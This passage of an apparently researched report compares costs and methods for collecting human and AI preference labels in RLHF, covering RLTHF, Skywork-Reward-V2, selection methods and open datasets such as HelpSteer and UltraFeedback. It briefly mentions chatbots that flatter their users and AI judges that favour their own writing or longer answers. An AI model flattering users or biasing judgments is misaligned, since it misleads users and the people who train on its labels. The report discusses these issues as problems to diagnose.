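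Models trained with true labels for 20% of comparisons predicted preferences well enough to close 75–86% of the gap between models trained only on AI labels and models trained only on true labels. The users and their preferences were simulated, though. With real people, the method would miss a group whose opinions all four models misread in the same way.

### Finding the model's mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for mistakes after a model has labeled the data. Their procedure has five steps:

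1. GPT-4o labels the pairs in a random quarter of the dataset, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's choice. Where support is strong, the label is usually right. Wrong labels collect at the other end of the ranking.
3. They reverse the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, without asking anyone, and send the next pairs in the ranking to people.
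4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with strong support. The team leaves out many of the doubtful ones, then repeats the ranking and labeling.
5. The final reward model labels the whole dataset.

Xu's team tested this on 161,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries from OpenAI. People labeled 6% of the Anthropic pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. The win rates below show how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each trained chatbot better than its starting model.

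| | Anthropic data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels placed at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The share of human work needed, which seems to be 6% or 7% in these results, depends on the size of the dataset. All the human labels went to one quarter of the data, so people labeled about 24% of that quarter for the Anthropic data and 28% for the summaries. That is close to the share that $10,000 buys in the example. When the team used only an eighth of the data, about 20,000 pairs for Anthropic's dataset, the smaller variety of examples appeared to limit accuracy. Anyone with only 20,000 pairs in total therefore shouldn't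 expect human labels on 6% of them to be enough.

The "human" labels were also unusually clean. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the labels it disagreed with, which were 25% of Anthropic's and 20% of OpenAI's. They used the resulting labels both as the correct answers and as the simulated annotators' responses, so the annotators were always counted as correct.

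The researchers did this because mistaken human labels tend to fall among the same difficult pairs that the method sends to people, and the errors then spread through later rounds. A chatbot trained on the reversed labels also beat its starting model more often than one trained on the originals (55.7% against 51.0% on Anthropic's data), so the reversals probably fixed more labels than they spoiled. But a team that hires ordinary annotators will still have the problem that the researchers removed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reward model can locate an AI labeler's mistakes, but much weaker evidence that 6% of ordinary annotation can replace all of it.

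The repetition and filtering in step 4 were needed as well as finding the right pairs. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 75.0% to 87.7% with repetition and filtering, but the same amount of labeling raised it only to 75.8% without them.

### Using people to set the standard

Skywork AI, a Chinese company, used people mainly to guide its AI labelers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how the company built the data for a set of reward models released in 2025. Skywork gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, far too many for people to check. At $2 each, human labels for just the 26 million pairs it kept would have cost $52 million.

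People first verified a small, varied set of pairs. The company then tested its reward model on that set, looked for unverified pairs similar to the ones the model got wrong, and had a group of language models label them. For each new pair, the company gave the language models similar examples that people had verified. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

The remaining pairs needed no human work. If the reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the company could keep the pair. Otherwise, the language models decided. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. About 5 million pairs passed without any new labeling.

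The best standard model from this process, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was nearly nine times as large. The dataset's size alone didn't explain the gain, because adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to an early version brought no improvement over the starting model.

The company also found that, in the first round, filtering by AI alone raised the average score by 0.1 points and human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI labelers similar human-verified examples added another 0.9.

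How the annotators worked made a large difference:

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| The notes, plus search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 3.2 |

In Skywork's experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the answers barely outperformed AI filtering. This suggests a team might do better with fewer, more carefully researched labels, though the experiment didn't compare the options at equal cost. If a researched label cost $6 instead of $2, the $9,800 in the example would buy about 1,630 of them. Skywork also couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models as labelers at that scale, and stronger models might need less human help.

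### Starting with human labels

Huang and colleagues reverse the order that Xu's team used. People first label 15% of the pairs, and the reward model then labels more pairs itself. The model starts with pairs where it rates one answer clearly good and the other clearly bad. It then moves to pairs of answers that are similar in quality, keeping only those where its scores are far enough apart. The process stops when too few pairs pass this filter.

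This raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Llama 3 8B from 56.9% to 68.6% on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. The researchers then varied the starting labels, using the list price of 67 cents for human labels.

| Starting labels | Cost per pair in the whole dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15% from GPT-4o | $0.002 | 67.6% |
| 15% from people | $0.10 | 68.6% |
| 60% from people | $0.40 | 71.8% |
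| 100% from people, no self-labeling | $0.67 | 70.5% |

Replacing the initial AI labels with human ones raised the cost 50-fold and improved accuracy by about one point. Raising the share of human labels from 15% to 60% improved accuracy by more than three points. At $2 a label, the team with 20,000 pairs could afford the 15% version for $6,000, but the 60% version would cost $24,000.

The paper groups UltraFeedback, one of its four datasets, with human-labeled data, but GPT-4 produced the labels. The results on UltraFeedback therefore show that self-labeling can imitate GPT-4 cheaply, but they are little evidence that it can replace people.

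Xu's team had much less success with self-labeling. When the team removed the human labels from its method, accuracy was still near 75% after five rounds. Its reward model already had GPT-4o mini's labels for every pair, while Huang's started with a small sample of labels and had more room to improve. Self-labeling can probably apply the judgments in the first labels to more pairs, but it can't add judgments those labels lack.

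### Could an auction lower the bill?

Zhang and Duan (2024), in *VickreyFeedback*, try to save money on the answers instead of the judgments. Four language models each submit an answer to a prompt and declare its quality. The buyer takes the two answers with the highest declared quality and pays both suppliers at the second-highest value. This adapts the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what an item is worth to them.

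That protection is weaker here because the second-place supplier sets its own payment and can earn more by exaggerating. The proposed measure of quality is answer length, which would reward padding.

Zhang and Duan tested the auction without real bids or human annotators, using existing GPT-4 scores as the declared quality and token counts as the cost. Pairs chosen by the auction used more tokens on average, because better answers tended to be longer, but they gave better results at a small budget of about 15 million tokens. With a larger budget, ordinary pairs did as well.

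Generating answers is also a minor expense when people do the judging. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 15 million tokens cost $150, the same as 75 human labels at $2 each. The auction could help a team that uses AI for everything, but it doesn't determine which pairs a person should judge.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget between asking people for the correct label and asking them which of two AI-generated labels is better. Its method learns the best split from the data.

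### Is careful selection better than chance?

Researchers disagree about which pairs are most worth labeling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favors near-ties because their outcome is the hardest to predict. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) favors pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Near-ties are informative if the labels are reliable, but people often label them inconsistently, as in the last row of the budget table. People label clear differences more reliably, although a model may already predict those labels correctly.

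Tests of selection methods conflict too. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) found that pairing answers as in a Swiss chess tournament, with each match chosen for the information it should provide, clearly beat random pairing on tight budgets. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit over random selection when training chatbots on fresh comparisons of their own answers. The method it tested picked prompts where the chatbot was uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large predicted gap. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

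Selection did help one small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained for harmlessness on random pairs. Oh and colleagues used AI labels and models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models. They also studied which pairs to label, while a hybrid pipeline chooses whether a person or a model labels each pair. Even so, a team should compare its router with random selection before paying for anything complicated.

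A stronger model can also judge some of the difficult pairs. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends it the pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. *HyPAC* (2026) adds people as a last step. It assigns each item to a cheap model, a reasoning model or a person, aiming to minimize cost while keeping errors below a chosen limit. If the reasoning model cost 10 cents per pair, it could judge 5,000 pairs for $500, the price of 250 human labels. However, *HyPAC* generally treats human labels as correct, so its error limit actually limits disagreement with annotators.

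### Errors that never reach a person

A router based on uncertainty can't find mistakes that the model makes with confidence. Suppose GPT-4o picks the longer answer in 1,000 pairs where people would pick the shorter one. A reward model trained on its labels learns the same bias and strongly supports all 1,000 choices, so none of them goes to a person. Step 3 of Xu's method could make this worse by reversing correct labels that conflict with the bias.

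Xu and colleagues ask people to check some confident labels, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 20 pairs in a project with 20,000. If 5% of the confident labels were wrong, a check of 20 would find no mistakes 36% of the time. Checking 400 random pairs would cost $800, find about 20 mistakes, and leave enough money to send 4,500 pairs to people.

Routers can also fail on new kinds of prompts. Skywork's search looks for pairs similar to known mistakes, so it will probably miss a type of mistake that doesn't appear in the human-verified set. The problem returns whenever a lab trains a new version of its chatbot, because the answers change. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a system for labeling e-commerce data, treats each human review as both a decision on that item and a new label to learn from. This helps only if some reviews cover items that the router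 would normally leave to AI.

Random checks also help a team decide how far to correct the AI labels that nobody reviewed. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that always applying the full correction leaves an error that depends on the number of human labels, however many AI labels the team adds. With plentiful AI labels, the best share of the correction to apply is

$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

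Here B is the AI labels' bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the random variation in human labels that the AI labels don't explain. If the AI labels are off by 5 percentage points, as in the earlier example about answer length, and S is 0.25, a team with 100 human labels should apply half of the correction those labels suggest. With 400, it should apply 80%. Frankel and colleagues adjust this share at each training step and report better results than earlier ways of combining human and AI labels, on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

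All of this assumes that annotators use their own judgment. If they can see an AI suggestion, they may simply accept it, and a $2 human label then contains no more information than a one-cent AI label. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes hidden test items on which the AI assistant's answer is deliberately wrong, so that a buyer can tell which annotators are checking the suggestions and pay them accordingly. Using one in ten of the 4,500 human labels for such tests would leave the team 4,050 for new pairs.

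## What can universities and open-source projects afford?

A university group can usually afford thousands of human comparisons, but not the large, repeated collections that labs buy. Open-source projects have therefore relied on volunteers, datasets that companies gave away, and labels from companies' models. AI labels are the cheapest option and have made open chatbots competitive, but open models trained on them also learn a closed model's judgments.

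### A $500,000 contract and an academic budget

Lambert gives the example of a fairly small vendor contract that costs about $500,000. That is more than 100 times what two academic teams, led by Bansal and Dubois, seem to have spent on human judgments. MultiPref, a larger open dataset, has 10,461 comparisons with four annotations each, according to *ResponseRank*.

| Project | Human judgments | Approximate cost | Basis for the cost |
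|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 6,000 | $1,000 | Reported spending |
| Dubois and colleagues | 10,000 | $3,000 | The crowdworker price they reported |
| MultiPref | 42,000 | $63,000 | Five minutes each at $18 an hour, before platform fees |
| A small vendor contract | 220,000 | $500,000 | Lambert's example, at $2.25 each |
| Llama 2 | 1.4 million | $6–10 million | Lambert's estimate |

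A university group with $50,000 for annotation could buy about 22,000 comparisons at $2.25 each, as many as Anthropic collected in the last five weeks of its 2022 project. That is enough to train a reward model for a narrow task, but the group would have no money for another round of comparisons once its model had changed.

The same budget buys far fewer comparisons of long answers. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), researchers asked 16 annotators to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of research reports and had at least three of them judge each pair. At a billed rate of $27 an hour, three judgments per pair would cost about $17, so $50,000 would pay for about 3,000 pairs.

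### Problems that a larger grant wouldn't solve

Even a group with $500,000 may struggle to find a vendor, because vendors favor customers with large budgets. But Lambert writes that the best vendors want well-regarded AI teams as customers to improve their own public image, so a famous university may get a contract that a lesser-known one can't.

By default, these contracts often prohibit the buyer from releasing the data. That matters little to a company that wants to keep its data secret, but it could defeat the purpose of an academic project. At least some customers can negotiate the terms. Scale AI supplied annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and for most of its successor, and Nvidia released both datasets.

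The buyer also needs working training software before the first delivery. Lambert's team at Hugging Face learned this when it first bought human data. It bought written answers and preference comparisons. Only the written answers worked out, and they became No Robots, a public dataset, according to Interconnects.

The comparisons needed much more preparation. To improve each weekly batch, the team had to train on the previous one, measure the result and tell the vendor what to change. It wasn't ready to do this well, and many of the pairs it paid for contained two bad answers. Delays matter less for written answers, which don't go out of date in the same way.

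A new team could reduce this risk by getting its training and tests to work on free comparisons before signing a contract. Lambert says in his course that using even simple preference data requires a robust training recipe.

### Volunteers: OpenAssistant and Arena

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a volunteer effort to write and rank chatbot conversations, which the German nonprofit LAION started in 2022. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, played the part of the assistant, rated messages and ranked alternative replies, completing over 625,000 tasks in total. If each task took three minutes, paying people $18 an hour for the same work would have cost about $560,000.

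Volunteers didn't divide their effort evenly among the tasks. Many said they most enjoyed replying as the assistant, but this took more work, so the project awarded extra points for it. Volunteers wrote so many opening prompts that the project held a lottery to choose which to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 consist of a single prompt and only 10,968 are complete. The contributors were also a narrow group. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26.

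Volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers rather than by the model in training, which was the biggest limitation for RLHF. Reinforcement learning on these rankings raised one 30-billion-parameter model's rating against other chatbots from 979 to 1068, but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that the mixed results were partly due to using replies written by volunteers.

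Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, has attracted far more people by offering free access to chatbots in return for votes. Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports more than 10 million users and tens of millions of votes. Researchers can download only a small part of this data. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) announced 33,000 conversations with votes, and LMArena (2025) released another 140,000 from April to July 2025, which together make up less than 1% of the votes. LMArena says the site had also released 1.5 million prompts by April 2025, but a prompt alone doesn't record a preference.

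Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 128,287 comparisons from the 2025 release, covering 53 models. Its license allows commercial use. A university could not easily afford to buy that many comparisons. But the votes are noisy, as Driss and colleagues found, and they cover other developers' models.

Before releasing more votes, someone has to check the conversations for private or harmful material. Lambert told Latent Space that this worried Arena's organizers when the site was still a small academic project. Arena now also has a business to protect. It sells evaluations to AI companies, and its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

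### What Nvidia and Meta gave away

HelpSteer2, a small dataset from Nvidia, contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each, and at least three people rated every answer. Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations, so they probably collected around 128,000 to keep three per answer. At $2.25 each, the annotations would have cost about $290,000, or $27 for every pair in the final dataset.

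That work produced unusually good data. In *HelpSteer2*, Nvidia trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on several open, human-labelled datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 79.1% for OpenAssistant's data and 73.9% for Anthropic's, which has about 15 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2. Nvidia's own, much larger model scored 92.0% with HelpSteer2, the top score in June 2024.

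The best reward models have since passed 95%, which makes them hard to tell apart. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two harder tests for Nvidia's next dataset. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word, and JudgeBench tests knowledge, reasoning, math and code. The best earlier reward models had scored 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench.

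HelpSteer3 has 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience as software engineers to judge code. Nvidia kept three judgments of each sample after filtering. At ten minutes each and a billed rate of $27 an hour, the judgments it kept would have cost about $550,000, not counting any discarded work or higher rates for specialists.

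The table compares reward models that started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model.

| Training data | Samples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 preferences | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| All of HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The whole dataset worked worse on both tests than the English parts alone. The newer data's advantage over HelpSteer2 therefore depends on which part a team uses, and a group with little money for computing might do well to start with a subset. Later in 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2 used human-verified pairs to guide AI labeling of millions more.

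The reward model with the best RM-Bench score also didn't produce the best chatbot. Wang and colleagues used each of the two specialized models to train a chatbot that started at 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests where an AI judges the answers. The English reward model raised the chatbot's score to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8.

Meta has released an even larger human dataset, Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Reproducing it at $2.25 per comparison would cost about $525,000.

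Their method also offers a cheap improvement for teams that collect their own data. Chatbots tend to give similar answers to the same question, so annotators often can't express what they want by choosing among them. When the researchers sampled sets of four answers in the usual way, an average of only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. The change requires only a two-sentence instruction and no extra annotation time.

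Donated datasets cover what the donor needed. HelpSteer2 leaves out code and languages other than English because its annotators weren't qualified to judge them. HelpSteer3 covers both, but its answers come from models that were popular in August 2024. A team using it to train a new model in late 2026 would get well-checked judgments, but they would be about answers that its own model would probably never write.

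### AI labels made open chatbots competitive

UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, uses GPT-4 instead of human annotators. GPT-4 scores several answers to each prompt, and developers typically pair the highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Labeling a version with about 100,000 pairs would cost roughly $6,000 at Lee and colleagues' 2023 price of six cents per pair, compared with $225,000 for human labels at $2.25 per pair.

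Lambert's team at Hugging Face succeeded with AI labels after purchased comparisons had not worked. Lambert told Latent Space that the team's Zephyr model, trained on the AI labels in UltraFeedback, was the first public model to show success with RLHF-style training. Until then, he said, open developers had done little beyond training on written answers.

The nonprofit research institute Ai2 took this much further with Tülu 3, released in November 2024. Lambert and his colleagues there had GPT-4o judge answers from many models, including their own. The preference data for their smaller model contains about 270,000 pairs. Labeling that many would cost $2,700 at a cent each, compared with about $600,000 for human labels. In the team's tests, the finished models did better on average than Meta's chat models built from the same Llama 3.1 base models. Ai2 published the data, the training code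 and the recipe.

The strongest argument for AI labels in open research is that they are cheap and remove the deadline that caused trouble at Hugging Face. A team can label its newest model's answers overnight and, if it finds a mistake in its software, label a fresh set the next day. Without AI labels, few academic groups could have studied training on preference data at a realistic scale.

Models trained on these labels also pick up the judge's preferences, including any tendency to favor its own writing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that AI labels shift important decisions from the people who contribute data toward the judge model and whoever writes its instructions. A university that uses a closed judge can't explain how the judge learned its standards, even if it publishes every label.

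Researchers may now use AI to filter even human labels. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, a November 2026 paper on reward models, draws on HelpSteer3 and other sources. It used a Qwen model to evaluate each pair and discarded those where the model's choice differed from the existing label. This probably removes many mistakes, but also cases where people saw something the model missed.

Inherited judgments matter less when a team wants a chatbot that follows instructions than when it wants to learn what different people value. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found that the values in 21 models' English answers matched only 41% of human preferences. An AI judge with similarly narrow preferences could not supply the ones those answers missed.

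### Who may use a closed model's labels?

Many AI providers prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models, which creates a legal risk for companies that train on datasets such as UltraFeedback. OpenAI has enforced its terms at least once, when it revoked ByteDance's access after reports that the company was training on GPT-4 data, according to Latent Space. Lambert said at the time that he didn't expect OpenAI to pursue individuals, but that companies should think twice.

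Nvidia worked hard to avoid such restrictions. It took prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, but removed ChatGPT's replies and had other models write new ones. For HelpSteer3, it also signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral that let it release answers from two of Mistral's models under a permissive license. A university group without lawyers would find it hard to do the same.

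Open-weight judges, which anyone can download and run, are now another option. The November 2026 paper used Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. A team using such a judge doesn't need a provider's continued permission to access it, though it must still follow the model's license. The team also inherits the judge's preferences, and the judge's developer may not have published its human preference data either.

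### Has any open model published its human preference data?

Lambert writes in his 2026 textbook that no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In his course lecture, he says "very few" have, which fits the evidence better.

OpenAssistant is an early exception. In 2023, the project released its models, rankings, code and the instructions it gave volunteers. Lambert may not count it, since the rankings compare human-written replies. Nemotron-4 340B, an open model from Nvidia, is a clearer exception. Its roughly 10,000 human comparisons came from HelpSteer2, a dataset Nvidia published with its annotation guidelines. Lambert's claim holds only if "fully open" also requires releasing the discarded annotations or the human data behind the other models Nvidia used.

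More recent datasets leave the question open. Wang and colleagues published HelpSteer3 with its guidelines, but they trained their chatbot from a Meta model that had already been through Meta's undisclosed preference training. Community Alignment is nearly six times as large as HelpSteer3, but Meta presents it as a resource for research, not as data used to train a particular model. Ruling out another exception would require checking the documentation of each of the many open models released in 2026.

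Lambert points out that without such data, outsiders can't check whether a leading model's behavior reflects the instructions its annotators received. If a chatbot flatters its users, for example, the cause could be the instructions, the annotators' own tastes or the training method, and each would need a different fix.

Response length affects HelpSteer3's English reward model much more than its multilingual one. When the wrong answer became longer, the English model's accuracy fell by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by 6.4. Scale AI's annotators, who judged the English data, also expressed stronger preferences than those from Translated, who judged the other languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

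Releasing a lab's old preference data would help universities and open-source projects, though perhaps less than the amount of data suggests. Lambert guessed on Latent Space that 20% to 40% of Meta's Llama 2 comparisons would be useful to outside researchers. That would still be 280,000 to 570,000 comparisons, or 7 to 14 times the number of samples in HelpSteer3.
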